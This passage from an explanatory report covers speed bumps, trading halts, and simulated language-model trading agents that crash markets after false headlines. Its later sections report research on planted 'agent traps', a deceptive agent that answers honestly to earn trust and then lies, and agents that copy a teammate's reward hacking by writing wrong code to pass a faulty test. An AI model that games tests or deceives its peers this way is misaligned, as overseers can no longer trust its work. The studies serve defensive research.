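Some speed bumps delay only the orders that would trade at once, and let traders withdraw waiting orders immediately.

| Exchange | What it delays | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| IEX | All incoming messages | 350 microseconds |
| TSX Alpha, Toronto, from 2015 | Orders that would trade at once | A random 1 to 3 milliseconds |
| Cboe EDGA, US, proposed in 2019 | Orders that would trade at once | Up to 4 milliseconds |

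The exemption matters when a large buyer splits an order among several exchanges. The pieces sent elsewhere trade first because Alpha delays its piece. Fast firms with sell orders on Alpha can see those trades and cancel their orders before the delayed piece arrives. In *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), Chen, Foley and colleagues found that Alpha's delay raised these firms' profits at the expense of other firms that post quotes and of the market as a whole. In the 2016 version, they reported that trading costs rose across the market for people who trade against waiting orders.

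The Bank of Canada's *G1* (2018) summarises a study that found no evidence of an effect on market-wide trading costs. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so neither study could cleanly isolate the delay's effect. The evidence that fast firms gained is more convincing than the evidence that everyone else's trading costs rose as a result, because the gain follows directly from how the exemption works. By November 2023, Alpha had replaced the random delay with a fixed one-millisecond delay, according to TSX (2023).

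*Order Protection through Delayed Messaging* (Aldrich and Friedman, 2018) models a market with pegged orders and finds that delaying everyone can lower traders' transaction costs but typically raises their queuing costs. IEX points to research by Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, who found that after IEX became an exchange, market quality improved in the shares it had traded most. His finding reflects IEX's whole design, including the Signal, and not just the coil.

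### The SEC's decisions and the options case

The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016. Rivals had objected that any delay would leave traders looking at out-of-date prices. SEC staff guidance treated delays of less than a millisecond as too small to matter, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2016).

The SEC rejected EDGA's delay in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020). EDGA had compared its plan to IEX's in its filing. The SEC's investor advocate criticised the plan for favouring traders who sent certain kinds of orders, according to Zwirb's *SEC Rejects Cboe EDGA Exchange-Proposed Trading Speed Bump*. Later in 2020 the SEC allowed IEX to use the Signal to move publicly displayed orders, and a federal appeal court upheld that decision in 2022. IEX had shown that 24% of its trading took place while the Signal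 was on, although it was on for less than two seconds a day (0.007% of the day).

These decisions are consistent if the distinction depends on who withdraws the quote. Each trader on EDGA would have had up to four milliseconds to decide whether to withdraw a quote, while IEX itself applies a published formula.

In January 2025 IEX asked to open an options exchange with the same delay. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. About 1.5 million different options trade in the US, compared with 11,000 different shares, and a change in one share's price can make hundreds of option quotes stale. IEX monitors eleven other exchanges and uses a formula to cancel or move a quote that is about to become unprofitable, but only for market makers. The SEC approved the plan in September 2025. Citadel Securities, which handles about 30% of US share-option trading, asked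 a federal appeal court to overturn the approval. At the hearing in April 2026, its lawyer said the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

Citadel's best point was that IEX changes a market maker's quote only when the old price would hurt the market maker. Suppose a market maker bids $1.00 for an option. IEX withdraws or lowers the bid if the option's value is about to fall to $0.95, but leaves it alone if the value is about to rise to $1.05, so anyone who sells at $1.00 then gets too little. Brokers must also send orders to whichever exchange shows the best price, so they cannot simply avoid IEX.

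Judge Rosenbaum, writing for a unanimous court, rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026 in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). She reasoned that market makers take on a special risk because they must quote continuously, and that the SEC could reasonably expect them to offer better prices once protected. She also held that nobody backs out of a trade, because an order cannot match a quote until it leaves the coil. IEX estimated that the formula would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, and for up to 0.2%, or about 47 seconds, for some options.

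Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* stresses how far the court deferred to the SEC. Rosenbaum asked only whether the SEC's conclusion was reasonable, and much of the evidence came from market makers who stood to benefit. It is still unclear whether they will pass the benefit on, but this should soon be measurable, since IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), which clears its trades.

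### False orders outlast the delay

IEX's delay blocks latency arbitrage, in which a trader reacts to a real price change, by giving the exchange time to move stale quotes. It does very little to stop a manipulator from creating a false or forced price change. Sarao's false orders usually stood for minutes, around a million times as long as the delay. With the delay, they would have appeared 350 microseconds later and misled the same programs.

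Coscia's method was faster, but one round of it still took about two-thirds of a second, roughly 1,900 times IEX's delay. He depended on cancelling his large decoy orders as soon as they began to trade, so a delay that covered cancellations would have made his method slightly riskier. EDGA's design would have helped him, because it delayed the orders that might have traded against his decoys but let him cancel the decoys immediately.

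Frequent batch auctions would do more against decoys this short-lived. If bids are sealed, an order placed and canceled within the same tenth of a second misleads nobody. An order that stays longer has to go through an auction, where it might trade. But if the exchange publishes unfilled orders after each auction, a trader like Sarao could still place decoys too far from the market price to trade.

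Neither device helps against real trades that set off a predictable program. The traders who outwitted Timber Hill needed no speed advantage, and a 350-microsecond delay does not stop a liquidation engine from closing a position. A manipulator also knows in advance when he will move a price, so he can send his order to IEX before he makes the trade that moves the price elsewhere. The delay then does not let the exchange react to the move before his order arrives.

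The Signal is also a predictable program. It reacts to quotes on other exchanges, so someone could trigger it by placing and withdrawing quotes there. For shares the gain would be small, because the Signal moves an order by only one cent. For options, a manipulator who wanted a thin book could use the Signal to remove market makers' quotes from it.

### A delay long enough for a person

IEX's speed bump lasts 350 microseconds. *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of*, by IEX co-founder Bollerman, puts that at a thousandth of the time it takes to blink. Even in a full blink, about a third of a second, nobody could read an order, judge it and stop it. Someone already watching, with a switch at hand and a clear rule for using it, might do so in several seconds. Citigroup's trader, who knew exactly what was wrong, took about three minutes to cancel, roughly 500,000 times IEX's delay.

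A three-minute delay on every message would ruin an ordinary market. Traders could not withdraw a quote until three minutes after bad news, so they would post very poor prices or none. If the exchange exempted their cancellations, they would have three minutes to back out of every trade. The delay would also slow only the arrival of orders, not the speed at which AI traders make decisions. A trading halt can give people the same three minutes without delaying everyone on calm days.

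## False news, from the hacked AP account of 2013 to 400 simulated AI traders

A speed bump delays an order whatever the trader's reason for sending it. Halts and kill switches also respond to orders and prices, so none of the three can detect whether traders are selling because of false news.

### A tweet and a press release

On 23 April 2013 someone hacked the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency. According to KQED, the account posted "Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured" at 1:07 p.m. Within three minutes, falling share prices had wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The Dow Jones index fell 143.5 points, or 0.98%.

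AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and the White House said the president was fine. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen, and the main indexes ended the day higher. Newsday reported that a group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army had claimed responsibility.

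There is little evidence that programs trading on the headline caused the fall, although people often cite the episode as an example of this. Gambini (2015), in *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic*, quotes a media scholar who warned about systems that analyse Twitter and act faster than people can respond. Daily Maverick reported only that "some traders" blamed automatic trading, and three minutes is long enough for a person to read a short tweet and sell. The 1% fall was far too small to trigger a market-wide halt, which today requires a 7% fall.

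An earlier hoax did more damage to a single company, the Californian technology firm Emulex. On 24 August 2000 Mark Jakob, aged 23, emailed a fake Emulex press release to his former employer, Internet Wire, which distributed such releases. It falsely claimed that the SEC was investigating Emulex, that its chief executive had resigned and that it was lowering its reported earnings. Several news organisations republished the release the next day. In the following 16 minutes, traders exchanged 2.3 million shares and the price fell by almost $61, according to the SEC's *Mark S. Jakob*. The SEC (2000) put the temporary loss in market value at $2.2 billion. Jakob pleaded guilty that December to two counts of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, according to the SEC's *Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001).

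The AP tweet came from AP's real account, which someone had hacked. The Emulex release came through a real distributor and real news organisations repeated it, so a trader who looked for a second source would have found several.

### How three language models responded to a headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how AI agents would trade on news like this. (Mengxiao Wang is not the Wang who simulated spoofing.) They began with single decisions by three language models: gpt-5.6-luna ("Luna" below), deepseek-v4-flash ("DeepSeek") and gemini-3.5-flash ("Gemini").

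Wang and Saxena showed each model 108 invented market snapshots, three times each. Each snapshot gave the recent prices of one stock and listed the account's holding as 300 shares. The model had to answer buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares. The snapshots covered three stocks and nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from −6% to +6%. The account either had just bought its shares or was already down 3% on them. Half the snapshots also included an unsourced one-line report that the SEC was investigating the company over accounting irregularities.

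When that line was present, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. They almost always sold the whole position.

Without a headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and the position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money on them. A model that sells because prices are falling can deepen a crash that someone else began. Luna would not add to a crash that began with a fall in price, though it could start one after a false headline.

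Wang and Saxena also tested Luna and DeepSeek with different news, replacing the SEC investigation with a chief executive's resignation or a cut in the company's forecasts. Together, the three stories roughly match the claims in the Emulex hoax. They also tried a longer prompt in which analysts summarised the market and a risk manager urged caution. For every combination of story and prompt, DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20.

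Selling on such a report can be reasonable. If a real investigation would cut the price by 20% and the report has a one in ten chance of being true, the expected loss from holding is 2%, which is more than selling usually costs. The models could not look anything up, so they had to either trust the report or ignore it. An agent with a search tool might do better. The trouble for the market comes from many agents selling their whole positions at the same moment.

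### Hoaxes the models might remember

The same models then received four hoaxes that had moved real prices, each attributed to the source it first appeared under. The four were the Emulex hoax, the AP tweet, a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, and a 2022 tweet from an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly.

| Share of decisions to sell | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
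| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, with "the President" | Almost none | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | Almost none | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of those answers it wrote that the item needed confirmation. Yet it sold every time on the Emulex release, which was also false. A formal press release probably looks like a better reason to trade than a tweet about an explosion.

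For the AP tweet, Wang and Saxena had replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President". When they restored the name, Gemini's selling fell from 96% to 28% of decisions. Of the 116 answers where it did not sell, 98 mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Some of those answers may have been based on Obama no longer being president, but many clearly drew on memory of the event. Either way, restoring the name did not make Gemini better at judging unconfirmed reports, since it usually sold when the name was missing. Memory of the 2013 hack also would not help it recognize a new hoax, which is what a manipulator would write.

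This matters when testing trading agents on famous past events, because a model can pass by remembering what happened.

### A market with 300-share traders

To find out what happens when many agents make these decisions together, Wang and Saxena simulated one hour of trading in a single stock. Its true value stays at $100, so any lower price is a mistake that the simulation can measure. Each second the price changes by

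$$\Delta P = \lambda \times (\text{shares bought} - \text{shares sold}) + \text{noise}$$

where λ is how far one share moves the price. It starts at $0.0004, so an order for 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents. When prices have been volatile over the last minute, λ can rise to five times that level, which imitates the thin order book of the 2010 Flash Crash.

The market also contains value traders, who know what the stock is worth. For every dollar the price is below $100, they buy 80 shares a second. If someone else steadily sells S shares a second, the price falls until the value traders are buying just as many, which happens at a gap of

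$$\frac{S}{80} \text{ dollars}$$

This formula is a simplification, but it comes close to the reported results. Wang and Saxena simulated two large sales as shocks. In the first, a seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula predicts a gap of $2.50, and the simulated price fell by 2.6%. In the second, which represents the selling of May 2010, a seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second. The formula predicts a gap of $9.17, and the simulated price fell by 9.2%, then recovered within minutes.

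The third shock is the false report of an SEC investigation. Each agent has a 14 in 15 chance of receiving it, because 14 of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed take news as input. Without any AI agents in the market, the report lowers the price by only 0.1%.

Each agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. The interval is based on TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several language-model agents act as analysts, traders and risk managers, and which took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. For most runs, Wang and Saxena looked up how often each model had bought or sold in similar snapshots and drew the agent's decision from those frequencies instead of calling the models again.

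### From 100 agents to 800

Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With DeepSeek agents, the false headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents used.

In one run with 400 agents, nothing happened for four minutes after the headline because the agents were still deciding. Then their orders arrived, and the price dropped to about $91 before recovering within minutes as the value traders bought. The agents sold 63% of their shares at least 5% below the true value. On average, investors in a market with 400 agents lost 5.2% of their holdings. Someone who had bet on a fall before posting the headline could have profited without hacking any agent.

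The same formula helps explain the result. Of 400 agents, about 373 see the headline. If each sells 300 shares within 240 seconds, together they sell about 467 shares a second, which opens a gap of about $5.80. The average deepest fall was larger, at 9.6%, probably because the orders arrived unevenly. When λ is at its highest, a single 300-share order lowers the price by 60 cents, and several in quick succession can briefly push it far below its average.

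The other two shocks involved no false news. After the smaller sale, which the market could absorb without agents, 300 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 94% of runs by selling once their positions were losing money. They also made the larger one worse:

| DeepSeek agents | Average deepest fall in the outside crash |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| 200 | 13.8% |
| 400 | 17.3% |
| 800 | 23.7% |

Luna agents, which ignored price changes, added nothing to either shock. Gemini agents added less than DeepSeek agents because they bought some of the dip.

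The results for the headline are firmer than those for price changes. Two of the models sold on the headline in every answer, so more answers would be unlikely to change much. The decisions about price come from only nine answers for each market state. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8 and 18.1% in most cases. But the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 0 to 100%, so the answers barely support that result.

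Looking up old answers could also have missed how a model reacts to prices that other agents have already moved, so Wang and Saxena had Luna make each decision live for ten minutes after the headline, in more than 10,000 calls. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, the same as with the looked-up answers.

### Which brakes worked

Wang and Saxena chose three controls that the published designs lacked. None of the 15 papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model, and none of the seven code releases enforced a loss limit outside the model. The designs were research prototypes that could not send orders to a broker, so a firm using one might add its own controls.

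The freeze blocks agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, without querying the model. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and caps the position at 300 shares. The source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. Wang and Saxena also tested a version of Limit Up-Limit Down, the US trading pause for single stocks. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

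| Brake | False headline | Smaller sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no brake | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit that stops the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The freeze did best overall. It responds only to the price, whether a headline, a large sale or something else caused the fall. It is more like a kill switch on every agent at once than a trading halt, because the value traders can keep buying while the agents wait.

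The trigger is also very sensitive. The market's settings imply that it fires at a fall of roughly 0.2% in a minute, which a few agents can cause by themselves. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times, for a total of about 24 minutes. DeepSeek agents had an average of 0.6 false stops an hour. Loosening the trigger reduced these averages to 1.5 for Gemini and 0.2 for DeepSeek. Combined with the loss limit, the looser trigger still kept the fall after every shock within 1.5 points of the fall without agents.

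A manipulator could use that sensitivity by selling about 500 shares at once, worth $50,000. By the same arithmetic, the sale would lower the price by 20 cents and might freeze all 400 agents for ten minutes. The freeze would do little harm in the simulation, where the value traders never leave, but it could do harm in a market where the agents supplied many of the buy orders, as market makers with automatic switches do.

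The loss limit came too late to prevent some crashes set off by headlines, because the agents sold on the news before they had lost any money. With the limit in place, 6% of runs with 400 agents still crashed.

The source check's perfect score against the false headline depends on the assumption that no second source repeats it. When Wang and Saxena let the check fail for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs, about as often as with 200 unprotected agents. The Emulex release would have passed a simple two-source rule, because several news organisations had republished it. To catch it, the rule would have to count those organisations as one source, since they were all repeating the same email.

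A freeze could also trap investors when bad news is true. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the stock's real value by 8%. Without the freeze and the loss limit, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind people who had held the stock. With both in place, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value, and investors did better because their agents could not rush to sell.

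### Why the exchange's pause never started

Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, or in any of 1,500 runs with the real hoaxes. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average at the centre of the band fell along with the price. Prices probably reached the edge of the band for a few seconds at a time, when several orders arrived at once, but did not stay there for the 15 seconds needed to trigger a pause. The band still made the fall slightly smaller, because no trade could happen outside it.

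The real band might have caused a pause in some runs, because its centre moves only after the average has changed by at least 1% and would therefore have followed the price more slowly. On the other hand, Wang and Saxena used the 5% band for large stocks, though their market is about as deep as a thinly traded stock's. Smaller stocks usually have a 10% band, which the price would have been less likely to reach.

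The pause did start in the outside crash, about twice per run, and prevented roughly half of the extra fall the agents caused.

### Stop-losses and faster agents

Many investors would expect a loss limit to sell the position, as a stop-loss order does. When Wang and Saxena replaced their original limit with a stop-loss order at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

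As in the liquidation cascades on crypto exchanges, each forced sale triggers others. If the 400 agents sold all 120,000 of their shares within a few seconds, the price would drop by $48 with λ at its calm level, and by more because λ rises during a fall. The value traders cannot stop this in time, since they close only about 3% of the gap each second in a calm market. Real investors buy at more varied prices than these agents did, which would spread the sales out.

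The freeze did not help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it and went directly to the broker. In the outside crash, all 150 runs with both a freeze and stop-losses ended in collapse. An agent that stops trading at its limit may still lose money if the price keeps falling, but it does not push the next agent past its limit.

The outside crash also deepened, from 17.3% to 35.9%, when 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, because the value traders had to buy the same number of shares in a quarter of the time. Under the formula, selling 120,000 shares over 240 seconds, or 500 a second, opens an extra gap of about $6. Selling them over 60 seconds, or 2,000 a second, opens a gap of $25.

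A firm that cuts its agent's decision time from four minutes to one may help its clients sell before others do. But if every firm does this, they all sell at lower prices.

### How much depends on the set-up

Wang and Saxena changed the assumptions one at a time. With 400 agents, the false headline still crashed the market in every run under all but one of the changes. With 200, the result was much more fragile:

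| Change | Runs that crash, 200 agents | Runs that crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Volatility does not raise λ | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as many purchases by value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Five types of investor instead of one | 4% | 100% |
| Three language models mixed | 92% | 100% |
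| Decision times vary from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

The exact threshold of 200 therefore means little, because it depends on large single orders in a market that thins as it falls. An execution algorithm that sold in small pieces would avoid much of the problem at that scale, but it would not save a market with 400 agents.

The timing of the agents' decisions matters most. When agents take different amounts of time to decide, they sell at different times, so the value traders can buy from the quick ones before the slow ones are ready to sell. With varied decision times, only 13% of runs crashed with 400 agents, but 97% did with 600.

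Neither timing is clearly more realistic. Real agents do not share a 240-second clock, which favours the milder result. But some agents may start work when a news alert arrives, and those using the same software could all finish at nearly the same moment. Their orders would arrive closer together than in any of these tests.

The 400 agents hold $12 million of one thinly traded stock, or $30,000 each, and few small stocks are likely to have that many AI-managed accounts today. Wang and Saxena found that the number of agents needed for a crash grows roughly in proportion to the market's depth, with up to 1,500 needed in a market five times as deep. That is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to own the same stock and make decisions the way one model does.

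Giving agents different personalities reduced the selling after the headline, because agents told to act as value investors or long-term savers held on. But agents told to follow trends sold when prices fell. As a result, the Luna agents, which had previously ignored falling prices, turned the smaller sale into a crash in every run.

The value traders are the least realistic part of the market. They always know the stock is worth $100, and they keep buying however far it falls. Real buyers who saw the same headline might have doubted the stock's value and waited, as some did in the Flash Crash. The price would then have fallen further. But real markets have other traders who might have bought sooner.

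### When language-model traders know what a stock is worth

The agents in Wang and Saxena's market never receive an estimate of the stock's value. They can react to prices and news but cannot tell when a share has become cheap, so the simulation leaves out one way AI agents might steady a market.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave their agents such an estimate. Their simulated stock is worth $100 at first, then $120, then $90. Some participants trade at random, and the rest are agents that all run on one language model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. As agents replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. The best results came from the model that placed the largest orders when the price was wrong.

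The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's information in every round, all falsely stating that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high and telling the agents to use a lower one. In a market with only AI agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were harmless, but only 42% of Sonnet's orders and 54% of Haiku's did so when the comments were false.

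This is a harsher test than one false headline because the comments never stopped, nobody contradicted them, and they included an instruction. An agent that obeyed might have been following orders from a source it trusted, without judging the claim. Still, the two experiments agree that agents can improve prices when they share good information, and that the same agents can distort prices badly if someone corrupts what they all read.

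Ross and colleagues also asked whether using a variety of models would help. They compared the decisions of seven models in 64 situations, after removing the part that a correct response to the price would explain. If each model's leftover behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the average of N models has a variance of

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

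Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the data, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and even an unlimited number of models could reduce it only to 0.010. More capable models were more alike, and coming from the same company made no significant difference.

The evidence suggests a link with capability but does not establish it. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The market experiments used one model at a time and did not test whether a population of stronger, more similar models produced worse crashes.

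Wang and Saxena's results partly support the argument. Mixing three models from different companies barely reduced the crashes after their false headline, because all three sold on it. But one of them, Luna, ignored the AP tweet that made the other two sell. Mixing models seems to help against some hoaxes but not others, and nobody can know in advance which kind a manipulator will write.

### Other simulated markets

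Other researchers have found similar crowding, according to Wang and Saxena's review. Apte's 2026 stress test found that shared prompts concentrated the actions of language-model traders. In TwinMarket, from 2025, such traders formed price bubbles on a simulated social network. But in a 2026 simulation by Li and others, language-model traders changed their trading style only partly as research on human investors would predict, so the traders in all these studies may be poor stand-ins for people. This matters less when studying how AI agents themselves will behave.

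Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, used a language model to suggest how aggressive, patient or cautious four types of ordinary trader should be, based on data from 66 sharp falls in bitcoin futures. With those settings, the market crashed in 17.6% of simulated runs, compared with 0.8% when the researchers drew the settings at random from a wide range. The language model did no trading, so the result is not direct evidence about the danger of AI agents.

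In the bitcoin simulation, unlike in Wang and Saxena's market, market makers cancel their orders and leave when prices become too volatile, each at its own threshold. A freeze on AI agents looks safe when the remaining buyers are certain to stay, but it would be tested harder if the fall that triggered it also drove the market makers away.

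## Manipulation that spreads through networks of AI agents

Wang and Saxena's simulated traders affected one another only through the share price. Many AI agents work in teams and read one another's messages, code and notes, so a false claim or a bad habit can spread between them without moving any price. A circuit breaker trips when a measured number, such as a price, falls too far, but a network of messages has no single number that falls when something goes wrong.

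### Five traps for groups of agents

*AI Agent Traps* (2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes ways to manipulate AI agents by planting material where they will read it. Five of its categories are "systemic traps", which exploit how groups of agents behave.

| Trap | How it works | What researchers have shown | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | A planted signal sends many similar agents after the same thing at once | Learning programs overcrowd the best option with no attacker present | Causing this on purpose among agents in everyday use |
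| Interdependence cascade | Each agent's reaction sets off the next | An image that disables safeguards spread to almost every agent in a simulated population | A fake report that starts a cascade among real agents |
| Tacit collusion | A planted public signal helps competing agents keep prices high | Pricing programs learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages | An attacker steering them with the signal |
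| Compositional fragments | Pieces that look harmless become harmful when agents combine them | Single models with a hidden trigger reacted only when all its parts were present | Spreading the parts across several agents |
| False identities | One person runs many agents that pose as independent | Fake drivers misled navigation apps, and fake agents pushed a group towards a wrong answer | Swinging the decisions of large agent communities |

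Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. The paper, however, calls the systemic traps "more theoretical" than some of the others, and the evidence for several of them supports only part of the claim. The pricing programs, for example, colluded without anyone trying to manipulate them. The congestion trap has gained some support since the paper appeared, because Wang and Saxena simulated something close to its example of a headline that makes trading agents sell together.

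The evidence is strongest for manipulation through false identities. Language models tend to go along with a group, and they can mistake the views of several agents run by one person for independent opinions, though a manipulator may not need a group.

### One agent that never changes its mind

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied how far a single dishonest agent can sway a group through argument alone. They borrowed a formula that sociologists use for human opinions, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. After each round of discussion, agent i's belief in a given answer becomes

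$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Big]$$

Here b is a probability, and s is what the agent believed before it heard from anyone. The agent's stubbornness, γ, is the weight it keeps on that first belief. The agent splits the rest between its current view (α) and its neighbours' views (1 − α). The share of attention it gives each neighbour is w.

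If the honest agents have no stubbornness and one agent never changes its belief, every agent connected to it eventually adopts that belief. This happens even if the others outnumber it and give its belief little weight, because only its belief stays fixed.

When agents are somewhat stubborn, the outcome depends on the shape of the network. In an invented example, five honest agents start out certain that an answer is wrong, and a sixth insists that it is right. Each honest agent has γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5 and divides its attention equally among its neighbours. The table compares the resulting beliefs with what Abedini and colleagues measured in real groups of six agents. The two columns measure different things, so only the order is comparable.

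| Where the stubborn agent sits | Honest agents' final belief in the wrong answer (example) | Attack success (experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| At the hub, where the others hear only from it | 82% | 65% |
| In a group where everyone hears everyone | 47% | 33% |
| At the edge, where only the hub hears it | 30% | 24% |

Adding honest agents helps much more in some networks than in others. Raising their number from five to 100 cuts the figure for the fully connected group from 47% to 4%, but the figure for the hub network stays at 82% because each agent still hears only from the hub. Many agent systems have a hub, an orchestrator that hands out work and collects results.

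In the experiment, groups of agents answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds. The attacker received a wrong answer and instructions to defend it, and attack success measures how often honest agents dropped a correct answer for a wrong one. The formula fitted the agents' stated beliefs well, accounting for 85 to 98% of the variation depending on the model and the task. Fitted to only the early rounds, it still accounted for 77 to 97% of the variation in the last three, which is surprisingly good given that it doesn't use what the agents wrote. It is less clear whether the formula would work for agents doing open-ended tasks, where beliefs are harder to express as a few probabilities.

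Making every agent more stubborn reduces the attacker's influence, but it also stops honest agents from correcting one another.

### Paying less attention to unreliable agents

Abedini and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the attention a bad agent gets. The system's owner asked every agent ten warm-up questions with known answers and gave each a trust score equal to its accuracy squared, so an agent that got 80% right scored 0.64. The scores appeared next to the agents' messages, with instructions to rely on the scores more than on a simple majority.

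This worked against an attacker that gave wrong answers from the start. The researchers also tested an attacker that answered the warm-up questions honestly and then began to lie. To counter this, the owner kept checking answers on a random 20% of the later questions and adjusted the scores.

| Attack success | No scores | Warm-up scores | Warm-up scores, attacker honest at first | The same, with later checks |
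|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

An attacker that has earned a high score is more dangerous than one in a system without scores, because the other agents have instructions to believe it. The hackers who took over AP's Twitter account benefited from the same kind of trust. Abedini and colleagues call the later checks an effective countermeasure, and the checks did undo most of the damage. But for three of the five models, the patient attacker still did better than it would have without scores.

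This was a worst case, since the attacker knew exactly when the warm-up took place. But the test also made the defence easier by giving the owner an answer key, which nobody has for a breaking news report. An attacker could also be honest about everything except the one decision it is targeting, and random checks would then probably miss it.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also influence one another without arguing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on whether agents copy a teammate's cheating. Most used gpt-5.6-luna, the model that ignored the AP tweet in Wang and Saxena's tests.

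Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent violated its instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer to pass the test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, marked accepted or rejected depending on whether it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

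Some teams cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, a third of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he removed that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. But in a study by Hu and others, which Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

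### Why rejecting the cheat was not enough

Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Agents copied it less when the record marked it as rejected, but most still copied it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

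Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, and several gave the acceptance as their reason. A rejected cheat doesn't give them permission, but it still shows them how to pass the test. It may also have looked no worse to them than honest code, which got the same label because it failed the faulty test.

A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record had already accepted it. With one unlabelled cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

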